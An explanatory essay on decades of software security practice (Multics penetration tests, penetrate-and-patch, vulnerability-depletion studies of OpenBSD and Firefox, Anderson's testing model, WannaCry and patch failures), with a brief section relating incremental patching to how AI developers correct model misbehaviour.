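# What decades of patching software show about incremental defense against adversaries

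## Patching, mitigation and secure design

Computer security means making a computer system enforce its rules even when someone is trying to get around them. For example, one user must not be able to read another's files, and a visitor to a website must not be able to run programs on its server. Software usually fails to enforce such rules because a programmer made a mistake, and defenders have spent most of their effort finding and fixing these mistakes one at a time. A smaller number of engineers have tried to build software in which whole kinds of mistakes cannot occur.

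A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to cause harm or gain access. A vulnerability can exist in a program for years before anybody writes an exploit for it.

Defenders have four main responses to software vulnerabilities. A patch removes one known vulnerability from existing software. A mitigation leaves vulnerabilities in place but makes them harder or more expensive to exploit. Class elimination changes a language, interface or design so that programmers can no longer write one kind of vulnerability, or can write it only in marked places. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, given stated assumptions. Adversarial incrementalism is defending against an adapting opponent by accumulating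 patches and mitigations. Software is secure by construction when its makers rely on class elimination or formal verification instead of later repair.

### One overflow, four responses

A program written in C might ask for a user's name and set aside 16 bytes of memory for it. C strings don't store their length. A zero byte marks the end, and the standard copying routine copies until it reaches one. A 15-letter name and its zero byte fill the space exactly, but a 100-letter name makes the routine write 85 bytes past the end, over whatever the program stores next to the name. This is a buffer overflow, the best-known kind of memory corruption, which covers all errors in which a program reads or writes memory it should not.

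The bytes next to the name often include a return address, which is where the processor resumes when the current routine finishes. If a user overwrites it by accident, the processor jumps to a meaningless address and the program crashes. An attacker instead enters a "name" that begins with a few machine instructions, continues with padding, and ends with the memory address of those instructions. When the routine finishes, the processor jumps to that address and runs the attacker's code with all the program's privileges.

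The patch adds a length check that stops the copying after 15 characters. This fixes that line completely, but it doesn't protect a routine elsewhere in the program that copies a file name without checking its length.

A mitigation works on all routines with overflow bugs at once, without anyone having to find them. The operating system can mark memory that holds data as not executable, so that a program halts if it jumps to code an attacker has injected there. Multics, an operating system of the 1960s and 1970s that let many users share one large computer, did this. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) ranks it as the most important of the hardware features that kept overflow attacks rare on Multics. Multics also laid out its memory so that an overflow ran into unused space and missed the return address. But these mitigations leave the overflow in the program, so an attacker can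 still use it to crash the machine or garble neighboring data, and can look for an attack that needs no injected code.

Changing the programming language goes further. Most of Multics was written in PL/I, where every string has a declared maximum length and the compiled code cuts off whatever does not fit. Karger and Schell write that programmers have to work hard to produce an overflow in PL/I and to avoid one in C. They add that overflows were still possible, so PL/I did not completely eliminate this class of bug. Modern memory-safe languages come closer. They reject a bad access before the program runs or stop it when it happens, except where the programmer has explicitly switched the checks off. These protections do not help existing C code unless someone rewrites it in the new language.

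Formal verification starts from a specification, here that no write ever lands outside positions 0 to 15. Suppose the patched routine keeps a counter *i* that starts at 0. As long as *i* is below 15 and the next character is not zero, the routine copies that character to position *i* and adds one to *i*. Then it writes the closing zero at position *i*. The proof is short:

- The copying step runs only when *i* is at most 14, so every letter lands at position 14 or lower.
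- Each step adds one, so *i* never exceeds 15.
- The closing zero therefore lands at position 15 or lower.

The proof doesn't depend on what the user typed, so it covers every input. Testing cannot do that, since there are 256^100 possible inputs of 100 bytes, more than 10^240. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler translates the program faithfully and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. It also covers only what is in the specification, so a program proven never to overflow can still show the user's name to the wrong person.

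### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Suppose a program contains 100 such overflows and ordinary use triggers each of them equally often. Fixing 99 reduces crashes by 99 percent, so counting repairs is the right measure for accidental faults. But an attacker searches for overflows deliberately, and one who can find the last overflow still gets in. The 99 repairs only lengthen the search. Whether that is enough to deter the attacker depends on how long the search takes and whether the prize is worth it, which cannot be determined from the number of repairs.

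An experiment on Multics shows how much the two kinds of reliability can differ. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then Air Force officers, were judging whether the system could hold military secrets. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes a program they wrote, called the subverter, which once a minute tried one of 22 operations that probed the security hardware. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year on the machine at MIT and made about 69,000 attempts, during which no component failed in a way that endangered security.

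While experimenting with the same program, they noticed that an unusual arrangement of instructions across three areas of memory made the processor skip its permission check. Ordinary software had little reason to contain that arrangement, but anyone who knew of it could read or change data they weren't permitted to access. Honeywell, the manufacturer, told them informally that the error came from a modification to MIT's machine, which Honeywell's engineers then repeated at every other site. The same tests therefore showed that the hardware was very reliable against random failure but insecure against deliberate attack.

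### How "penetrate and patch" got its name

Early computers ran one person's job after another, and guards and locked doors provided much of the security. Time-sharing changed that in the 1960s by holding many users' programs and data in one memory at once, while the users worked at terminals in other rooms. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's concern with computer security as a distinct problem to these machines. In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), stayed classified until 1975. The report observed that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every condition that might arise, and that observation still holds.

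Schell thought the Ware report listed problems but offered almost no solutions, so he commissioned a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, which reported in October 1972. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the panel found that "tiger teams", groups with official permission to attack a system, had beaten the controls every time they tried, and that patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. The Air Force was losing $100 million a year to inefficiency because it could not trust one machine with information at several levels of secrecy.

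Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, argued that fixing the flaws testers find does little to stop a hostile intruder as long as one usable flaw remains. They proposed instead a security kernel, a small core that checks every access to data, resists tampering by the rest of the system, and is simple enough for its designers to show that it is correct. Bugs outside the kernel would then not compromise secrecy. The idea later shaped the Orange Book, the US government's criteria for rating secure systems.

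Multics was the natural test of the older approach, because its designers had aimed at security from the start. Karger and Schell spent less than half of one person's time on the evaluation and set out to find one vulnerability each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They found three in the software alone. One was in how privileged code handled memory addresses supplied by users. A routine checked where an address pointed before the code used it, but a specially built address could point somewhere permitted during the check and somewhere forbidden when it was used. MIT's programmers responded by rejecting any address with the field that made this trick possible. Karger and Schell remarked that this stopped the one trick but left the general problem of checking such addresses unsolved.

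The developers knew that Multics had security holes. In February 1974 Jerome Saltzer of MIT circulated *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered the verified problems still unfixed at MIT. Karger and Schell considered Multics much better designed than its rivals and good enough for a setting where every user held a clearance, but unfit for one where some users might be hostile. They thought patches could not fix the underlying weakness of the operating systems of the day.

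Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, called the practice of finding and patching holes a "penetrate and patch treadmill" and gave reasons to expect it never to stop. New attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Junior staff with no special training succeeded when given the task. Most holes came from honest oversights in a hard design problem, so the people writing the repairs were liable to make the same kind of mistake. Honeywell corrected every implementation flaw the tiger team reported in Multics and built the corrections into a new machine. The team then broke into the new machine through a flaw the corrections had introduced.

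Schell had a stake in his conclusion, since the Air Force had ordered his kernel program to stop in 1976 and the article is partly a plea to revive it. His examples all come from evaluations in which he took part. The Multics sequel covers only one round of repair on a new machine, which is weak evidence about what twenty years of repair would do. His point that the designer must find every hole and the enemy only one does not depend on any of this, but it does depend on the last hole being easy enough to find.

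Later writers mostly repeated Schell's verdict. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), Landwehr, Bull and colleagues wrote that the search for flaws had in most cases been "unending", that repairs sometimes created new flaws, and that some flaws could not be repaired because the system needed them to work. They cite Schell and one other author for the claim that the search was unending, so it is better read as the settled opinion of the field than as a second measurement. They also conceded that better construction methods do not remove the need to test the finished system, a point Schell's admirers tend to pass over.

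In 1998 a panel at the Security and Privacy conference reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that the state of the art was still "penetrate and patch". William Arbaugh, who reports this in *Vulnerability Research*, found it disappointing but held that prompt patching gives a reasonable level of security. However, people installed patches late. *Windows of Vulnerability*, by Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, traces the life of a vulnerability from its creation through discovery, disclosure and repair to the automation of the exploit. In the three cases it studies, break-ins rose sharply after the exploit was automated rather than after the flaw was disclosed, and the patch had been available long before most of them. Owners could have avoided much of that harm by installing the patches promptly, even if the software had been written with just as many flaws. Three cases are a small sample,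 but they are evidence against dismissing repeated patching as wasted effort.

The argument has never really been settled. Marcus Ranum, who built security products, welcomed automatic updates in ;login:'s *The Network Police Blotter* (2000) as a way to get patches installed, but worried that they would make "penetrate and patch" respectable and give vendors less reason to test before release. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University quoted the 1973 warning forty years later in CERIAS's *Happy Anniversary* and saw no appreciable progress in practice. Later in 2013, Schell told a conference that the methods of the 1980s had produced bug-free software. A fellow panelist replied in Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) that such software was merely too hard to patch, and that it survived because people protected it with physical security and careful procedures.

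### The question for AI, and three measures

Developers of AI systems correct much misbehavior in the same piecemeal way. When someone finds a request or situation in which a model does harm, the developer trains the model against it or adds a filter. Schell's question of whether such repairs can ever produce a system that withstands an opponent who keeps looking for flaws applies directly here. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend, disagree about how far the security record can answer it. Separating three outcomes makes that record easier to interpret, because a defense can succeed on one and fail on another.

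- Does the pool of flaws shrink? Depletion is the hypothesis that finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves few enough behind to slow further discovery. The number of reported flaws is a poor guide, since it rises whenever more people look. It is more telling if discoveries slow down while the effort stays the same.
- Do attacks get costlier? This means the time, skill or money that a working exploit takes. A mitigation can raise that cost a great deal without removing a single flaw.
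- Does actual harm fall? Break-ins, thefts and outages depend on who bothers to attack and on how many owners have installed the patch, as well as on the software. Harm can therefore rise in the same year that the code improves.

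## OpenBSD and whether fixing flaws one by one uses them up

In 2004 almost nobody had checked whether fixing flaws uses them up in practice. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* searched the public records of several widely used programs for a slowdown in discoveries and couldn't establish one. Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found a slowdown in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made a point of looking for flaws. Both results can be right, partly because they concern different software and partly because neither study could measure how hard people were searching.

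### Rescorla's doubt about disclosure

Rescorla started from a decision. A researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the harm from those break-ins the public cost. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no harm at all. But an attacker may find the same flaw and use it in secret for a while, which adds a private cost, and once the secret leaks the public cost follows anyway. If *p* is the chance of such a rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

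*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

*p* has to exceed one half if secret use does as much harm as public use, and two thirds if it does half as much. Rescorla assumed that every rediscoverer is an attacker, which biases the calculation toward reporting. He left out the argument that embarrassment pushes companies to write better software, because he knew of no good data on it.

Depletion matters because it determines *p*, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and people will only ever find 100 of them. Any one flaw then has at most about a one in ten chance of a second discovery. A falling discovery rate suggests that the pool of flaws is limited and *p* is sizeable. If the rate stays constant, the pool could be practically endless, in which case *p* would be close to zero and each report would cause break-ins while preventing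 almost none.

Rescorla estimated the rate using ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. He took one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux and counted the flaws found in each quarter after its release. He also grouped flaws by the year, from 1997 to 2000, when they first appeared in any program he studied. He fitted straight lines and decay curves to each of the eight sets. Only the flaws introduced in 1999 showed a clear decline.

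When he pooled all 1,391 flaws with usable dates, discoveries did fall with age. But a program released in 2000 could not yet have a five-year-old flaw, and that alone produces a fall. He still took the pooled curve at face value and gave the half-life of a flaw as about two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another. His fitted constant works out to 2.8 years.

Even on that reading, he thought reporting flaws was not worthwhile. If someone will eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet only postpones the harm, but most people would rather suffer a harm later than now. Discounting future harm by 3 to 12 percent a year, he calculated that discovery by an attacker would have to do 12 to 52 percent more harm than discovery by a researcher for reporting to be worthwhile. He doubted that the difference was that large, since some observers believed secret attacks leaked within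 about a month. His advice was milder than his title, recommending somewhat less effort on finding flaws and more on faster patching and better records.

The main weakness is that his counts were too small to distinguish a slow decline from none. The FreeBSD line is fitted to 39 flaws. Seven of the eight fitted lines slope downward, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the sets overlap. For most of the lines, the margin of error is wide enough that a flat line fits too. The FreeBSD and Red Hat versions were also only about three years old when his data ended.

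ICAT also had a known defect. It often left out older versions that a flaw affected, because finders hadn't checked them. Ozment and Schechter later criticized the data for this. Rescorla had already pointed out that the error makes flaws look younger than they are. This should exaggerate any decline, so it is a poor explanation for why he saw so little of one. He had no answer to the problem of effort, because his only measure of how hard people were searching was the number of flaws they found, which was what he was trying to explain.

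Other researchers have since estimated *p* more directly, and CyberScoop compares three results. Trey Herr and colleagues put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent a year. The RAND Corporation put it at under 6 percent for about 200 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the maker has released a patch. Ozment had found 8 percent among bugs reported to Microsoft. None of these is close to zero, so the bleakest version of Rescorla's argument fails. Still, even at 20 percent, his inequality holds only if the private cost is more than four times the public cost. However, an unreported flaw faces the same risk again each year, so its lifetime chance of rediscovery is higher than any annual figure. These estimates don't settle the policy question.

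### Fifteen releases of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD as a test that could have extended Rescorla's result. They reasoned that if the discovery of flaws wasn't slowing down even there, it presumably wasn't slowing down in software whose makers cared less about security. But a slowdown in OpenBSD is weak evidence of one in an ordinary commercial program, because OpenBSD is close to the best case.

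The project also keeps a public record of every change to its source code, so Ozment and Schechter could date each flaw from the code itself, which Rescorla couldn't do. They began with version 2.3, released on 19 May 1998, because the developers had fixed many earlier flaws in a large audit without reporting them. They followed fifteen releases, about six months apart, for seven and a half years. They merged OpenBSD's security page with four public databases and got 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already present in version 2.3. They call these 87 "foundational" vulnerabilities, referred to here as "old flaws."

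Old flaws made up 62 percent of the total, and at least 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since 1998. "Milk or Wine" concluded from this match that most flaws were in old code because most of the system was old code, not because earlier programmers had been worse. Half of the old flaws found took at least 2.6 years to surface, and counting any still hidden in 2005 would raise that figure.

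Their count of old flaws by the release period in which each one was fixed shows the slowdown directly:

| Release periods | Old flaws fixed in each period | Total | Average per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven (versions 2.3 to 2.9) | 5, 11, 6, 5, 12, 12, 4 | 55 | 7.9 |
| Last eight (versions 3.0 to 3.7) | 3, 8, 6, 2, 2, 7, 3, 1 | 32 | 4.0 |

The average roughly halves, but the counts vary a lot from period to period. Seven old flaws turned up in the thirteenth period, more than in four of the first seven. The fifth and sixth periods had twelve each, so anyone who looked only at the first six would have concluded that things were getting worse.

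Ozment and Schechter therefore used several tests. The first half of the study period had 58 reports and the second had 28, a difference too large to put down to chance. The Laplace test, which checks whether the gaps between events are growing, showed a statistically significant decline only by the end of the sixth year. This partly reconciles their findings with those of Rescorla, who had run the same test on two programs with about three years of data each. In an earlier paper on a smaller data set, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had predicted a decline that began sooner and ran faster than the one he and Schechter later found.

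They also tried seven standard models of how testing improves software, and one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024, or from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42. An estimated 67.6 percent of the old flaws had been found, which implies about 42 were still hidden. The number still hidden is the least certain figure in the study, because it depends on extrapolating a curve to flaws nobody has seen. Better tools can find flaws that earlier searchers could not. Three of the twelve that AI recently found in the encryption library OpenSSL dated from 1998 to 2000, according to *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

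### What the missing effort figures could hide

The number of reports in a month depends on the product of the hours people spend searching, the number of flaws left, and the chance that an hour of searching exposes any given flaw. Ozment and Schechter observed only the product. If searchers had spent half as many hours on old code in the second half of the study, reports would have halved even if the number of flaws left had barely changed. If they had spent twice as many, the number of flaws left would have fallen much more than the number of reports did. Ozment and Schechter say that a proper measure would divide discoveries by effort and skill, and that vulnerability reports record neither.

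Testers' attention may have shifted to newer code. Ross Anderson of Cambridge University remarks in a 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that experienced testers concentrate on recently added code because most bugs are there. The OpenBSD counts are at least compatible with that. Flaws introduced after version 2.3 account for 18 of the fixes in the first seven periods and 35 in the last eight. Total fixes fell by a fifth, from 10.4 per period to 8.4, while fixes to old flaws fell by half. But there was also more new code to find flaws in by then, and the totals can't separate that from a shift of attention.

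When an outside supplier shipped one patch for several secret flaws, Ozment and Schechter had to count it as one flaw, which they say may make depletion look faster than it was. But the count also doesn't reflect the security gained from mitigations the OpenBSD team was adding, which made many remaining flaws less serious.

The OpenBSD study is decent evidence that capable people who keep looking can deplete the flaws in a fixed body of code. It is weak evidence about how quickly this happens, but it suggests the process is slow, since seven and a half years of work by an unusually careful team cut the discovery rate by about half.

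### New code brings new flaws

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Their data included 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. They dated each flaw by tracing the lines its patch changed back to the release that introduced them.

People found only 114 of the OpenBSD flaws after the period the earlier study covered. That is about eight a year, compared with about twenty a year before, so the slowdown seems to have continued. Shi and colleagues focused on density, the number of flaws in a release per million lines of code, counting flaws that people found only later. Density fell with almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that both programs became more secure.

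Part of that fall comes from the method. People have had 22 years to find the flaws in a 1998 release and about one year to find those in a 2019 release, so recent releases appear to have fewer flaws than they do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this bias for the last few releases, but it probably affects earlier ones too, because a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws in their data survived for more than seven years.

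They also found that the density of flaws in newly written code rose and fell from release to release with no steady improvement, and they conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Ozment and Schechter had similarly found, on a smaller scale, that the two releases after version 2.3 added code with more reported flaws per line than version 2.3 itself. Any improvement therefore came from people removing flaws rather than from programmers learning to avoid them.

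Comparing Firefox and OpenBSD also shows how much flaw counts depend on who is looking. Later counts put the average number of undiscovered flaws per million lines at about 46 for Firefox and 4 for OpenBSD, yet the typical flaw lasted 308 days in Firefox and 477 in OpenBSD. Firefox has far more users, a larger community of developers and a scheme that pays people to report flaws. Some of the difference in known flaws is surely due to more searching, which Shi and colleagues list among the reasons to distrust the comparison.

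If programmers keep adding flaws, the rate of repairs need not slow down. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether it did for the Mozilla family of programs, which includes Firefox, and for two widely used server programs, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat. They expected diminishing returns, with the rate of security fixes falling as flaws became scarcer and harder to fix.

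At Mozilla, the rate of fixes appeared to fall from about 1.4 a day to under 0.1, but Neuhaus and Plattner attributed the drop to developers moving their work to a different code archive at the time. The rate at httpd had been roughly constant since 2007, and the rate at Tomcat was rising. Neuhaus and Plattner found no sign that the supply of easily fixable flaws was running out.

Their data are limited. They could match only 21 of Tomcat's 89 published vulnerabilities to a fix, and they counted changes to the code, of which one Mozilla advisory needed 85. Their result does not contradict the OpenBSD study, because it answers a different question. The OpenBSD study followed a group of old flaws, which could only shrink, whereas a program under development also gains new flaws as existing ones are fixed.

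An invented example shows how misleading the repair rate can be. If programmers add 20 flaws a year and searchers remove a quarter of the existing flaws each year, the number of flaws settles at 80, since a quarter of 80 is 20. If the searchers then improve and remove half each year, repairs rise to 40 in the first year, then fall back to 20 a year as the number of flaws settles at 40. The software now has half as many flaws, but the repair rate is the same as before. In the long run, the repair rate matches the rate at which programmers add flaws, so it can't be used to tell how many remain.

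### The honeymoon after a release

Searchers have to learn a program to find its flaws, but all of these studies treat discovery as a matter of only how many flaws there are and how hard people look. Clark, Frei and colleagues, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and compared the wait for the first publicly reported flaw with the wait between the first and the second. With ordinary bugs, users find the obvious ones right after release and then reports tail off. If exploitable flaws followed the same pattern, the wait for the first would usually be the shorter of the two.

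The wait from a release to its first discovered flaw was usually longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. This was true of 431 of the 700 releases, or 62 percent, and the median first wait was 110 days. Clark and colleagues call this quiet period the honeymoon. If flaws were discovered at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time, so 62 percent is a moderate excess. Many of the releases were also closely related to each other, which makes the figure less reliable than it looks. But if the rate of discovery had declined from the day of release, the share would have been below half.

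Clark and colleagues then checked where the first flaws came from. In 77 percent of cases the flaw also affected earlier versions, so it had already survived at least one release without anyone reporting it. Most of the first flaws were therefore not easy finds in new code. The honeymoon was also shorter when the first flaw was inherited than when it was new. Clark and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since an attacker who has studied the old version already knows much of the new one. They acknowledge other possible causes. The first report may attract more people to look for flaws in the same program, or the tools that found one flaw may make the next easier to find.

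Short records are also unreliable for judging whether flaws are running out, because reports can rise for a year or two while searchers learn the code and then fall as they use up the flaws they can find. A quiet period after a release or a large rewrite is therefore poor evidence that the code has few flaws. Rescorla noticed a hint of an early rise in his own data and suggested that growing use of the programs might explain it.

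### Many rare flaws and one attacker

Engineers who test software for safety have studied how reliability improves with testing, and Anderson applied their theory to security. Each flaw has its own rate, the chance that an hour of testing exposes it. After *t* hours, testers have removed nearly all the flaws whose rates are well above 1/*t* and have barely touched those well below it. Suppose the rates spread out so that every tenfold band holds equally many flaws: as many that take 100 to 1,000 hours to show up as take 1,000 to 10,000. In symbols, the number of flaws with a rate near *r* is proportional to *k*/*r*, where *k* reflects how buggy the program was to start with. A flaw with rate *r* survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*rt*). Adding up the rates of all the survivors gives a total of

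*k*/*t*.

So ten times as much testing makes the next flaw ten times slower to appear, and no amount of testing brings the rate to zero. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the rate would instead decay exponentially, halving at regular intervals, which is the curve Rescorla tried. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit OpenBSD. The model that did fit has a rate that eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*. This loosely supports Anderson's picture, though the evidence comes from one program. It is also a reason not to rely on the estimate that two thirds of the old flaws were gone, since under this model the number of flaws found never levels off at a final total.

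A year earlier, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* had described an extreme case in which all the flaws are rare. A large program has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year testing. Brian, the defender, has to find Paddy's bug before Paddy uses it. With the source code, laboratories and allies, Brian can do the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

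If software has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, testers find one bug every 1,000 hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, finds 10,000 a year, or 1 percent of them, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1 percent. The paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, but those figures don't follow from its own inputs, and the correct ones strengthen Anderson's point. Brian's chance of finding the bug within ten years is only about 10 percent, although Anderson says he will find it in that time, while Paddy finds nine more. Anderson's 2002 paper repeats the setup with a defender who spends a million hours, and correctly gives him very little chance of finding the attacker's bug.

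The same inputs show what depletion does for Brian. Each bug survives a year of his testing with probability 0.99, near enough, and the time Paddy needs grows as the pool shrinks:

| Share of bugs removed | Bugs left | Hours for one attacker to find a bug | Years of testing Brian needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 900,000 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 50 percent | 500,000 | 2,000 | 69 |
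| 90 percent | 100,000 | 10,000 | 230 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 | 100,000 | 460 |

Halving the pool of bugs would strongly support the depletion hypothesis, but Paddy would need only one more year to find a bug. Removing 99 percent of the pool would stop Paddy if he worked alone, but an organization with a hundred people like him would still find a bug every year. Depletion does make attacks harder, since the effort required doubles each time the pool halves. But this assumes that nobody adds new bugs, which is hard to believe given the Firefox and Apache records.

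The example depends heavily on the assumptions that Paddy and Brian search independently and that all flaws are equally hard to find. Real searchers share tools, read the same papers and start with the same suspicious-looking code, so they often find the same flaws. Rediscovery rates of roughly 6 to 20 percent suggest that this overlap is substantial, although comparing them with Brian's 1 percent means little because Anderson invented his numbers. More overlap helps Brian, because he is more likely to repair the flaws Paddy was about to find.

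Rescorla's argument also depends on how often searchers find the same flaw. If they rarely do, a defender's discovery seldom deprives an attacker of a flaw, and both his pessimism about disclosure and Anderson's about defense follow. If they often do, reporting flaws is worthwhile even when many remain. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and the Chromium browser, ties the value of a report to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another honest finder reported it.

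Anderson considered how a defender might escape the trap. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy just needs a hundred helpers. A single change might remove many flaws at once, such as a new compiler that deals with every overflow of a certain kind. Or the designers could build something like Schell's security kernel, small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson did not expect the big software companies to build one soon, because it would make applications harder to write and those companies were competing to attract developers.

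## WannaCry and the delay between a fix and its installation

The OpenBSD and Firefox studies count a flaw as gone once developers have corrected the source code, but a hospital or household remains vulnerable until its own machines are running the corrected program. The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 happened during this delay. It infected more than 200,000 computers even though Microsoft had published a working fix 59 days earlier.

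### From March to May 2017

The flaw was in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), an attacker could run code on another machine by sending it specially built messages. Nobody at that machine had to open or click on anything. The main dates are in CERT-EU's *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017), an advisory from the security team that serves the EU's institutions:

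| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers posts EternalBlue, a working exploit for the flaw |
| 12 May | WannaCry, which uses EternalBlue, starts to spread |
| 13 May | Microsoft's patch is available for Windows XP and other unsupported versions too |

EternalBlue was one of a set of exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, as Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) states. WannaCry encrypted a machine's files and demanded about $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them. It also searched the internet and the local network for other machines with the same flaw and copied itself to them. Before doing any of this, it tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher made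 that address respond on the evening of 12 May, which ended most of the damage within a day.

### The damage to the NHS

The best public record of the outbreak comes from England's National Health Service, though it was not a particular target. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the outbreak disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

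NHS England counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. Five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere. No organization reported harm to patients, though at least 139 people with suspected cancer had an urgent appointment canceled. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost at £92 million. About £73 million of that was for IT work, mostly after the attack, and the department had little data to support that figure.

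Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had twice told trusts to install the patch, on 17 March and 28 April according to the National Audit Office. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the health service's chief information officer, gives slightly earlier dates and reports that none of the 80 affected trusts had applied the patch. NHS Digital could only advise trusts, and nobody at the center knew which ones had complied. It had inspected 88 trusts before the outbreak, and all of them had failed.

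The auditors found no clear link between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership. Those inspections had not focused on computer security, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether careless management was to blame. A trust's size seems to have mattered more. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust, and some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them running many versions of Windows. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, and trusts could not update those themselves. Smart adds that many doctors' practices needed a technician to visit.

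Luck also affected which trusts were infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England believes this was because WannaCry reached those regions before the researcher stopped it. The number of infected trusts is therefore a poor guide to how many were unpatched. Both reviews note that a properly configured firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, would have protected unpatched machines. This mitigation would have covered the old scanners too.

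### Fixes that fail before anyone installs them

Installation is the last of several steps. Developers first have to write a fix that closes the hole without breaking anything else. Then they have to adapt it to every release that people still run and get it to users before attackers exploit the hole.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson measured how often the early steps go wrong in open-source software. They started with 80,741 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities, and kept those that linked to a specific change in a project's code. This gave them 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. They then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix.

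Li and Paxson found more than one change for 682 of the vulnerabilities. In 242 of these cases, developers had made all the changes within a day, so Li and Paxson treated them as a single fix. They then read a random 50 of the remaining 440. In 26 the first fix had left the vulnerability partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error; 4 cases had both problems. Scaled up, these counts imply that about 7 percent of security fixes were incomplete and nearly 5 percent harmed the software. Developers typically took half a year to complete an incomplete fix and a month to repair a harmful one.

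Both percentages depend on those 50 cases, so with sampling error alone the first could be anywhere from about 5 to 9 percent and the second from about 3 to 7. Both true rates are probably higher than estimated, because the search missed any later repair that didn't mention the earlier one. The study covers changes to a project's code, though, and developers may have caught some of the harmful changes before release.

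At these rates, faulty corrections like Honeywell's to Multics in Schell's story add to the work of patching, but they are far too rare to keep it going forever. If about 11 percent of fixes have one problem or the other, and repairs of repairs fail equally often, then 100 vulnerabilities need about 112 repairs. Doubling the failure rate raises that to about 129. The continuing need for patches must have another source, such as new code. A single bad fix can still be serious, because the announcement shows attackers where to look.

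Li and Paxson point out that owners who have had trouble with an update may put off the next one. It is rational for a hospital to test each patch before installing it on machines that doctors depend on.

Nearly 70 percent of the fixes in the study were in the project's public code before anyone announced the vulnerability, and more than half were there over a week earlier. Open-source projects usually save up fixes for their next release. Until then, users have no update to install, while anyone who watches the code can read the fix. For 21 percent of vulnerabilities, the announcement came before the fix, and over a quarter of those still had no fix 30 days later.

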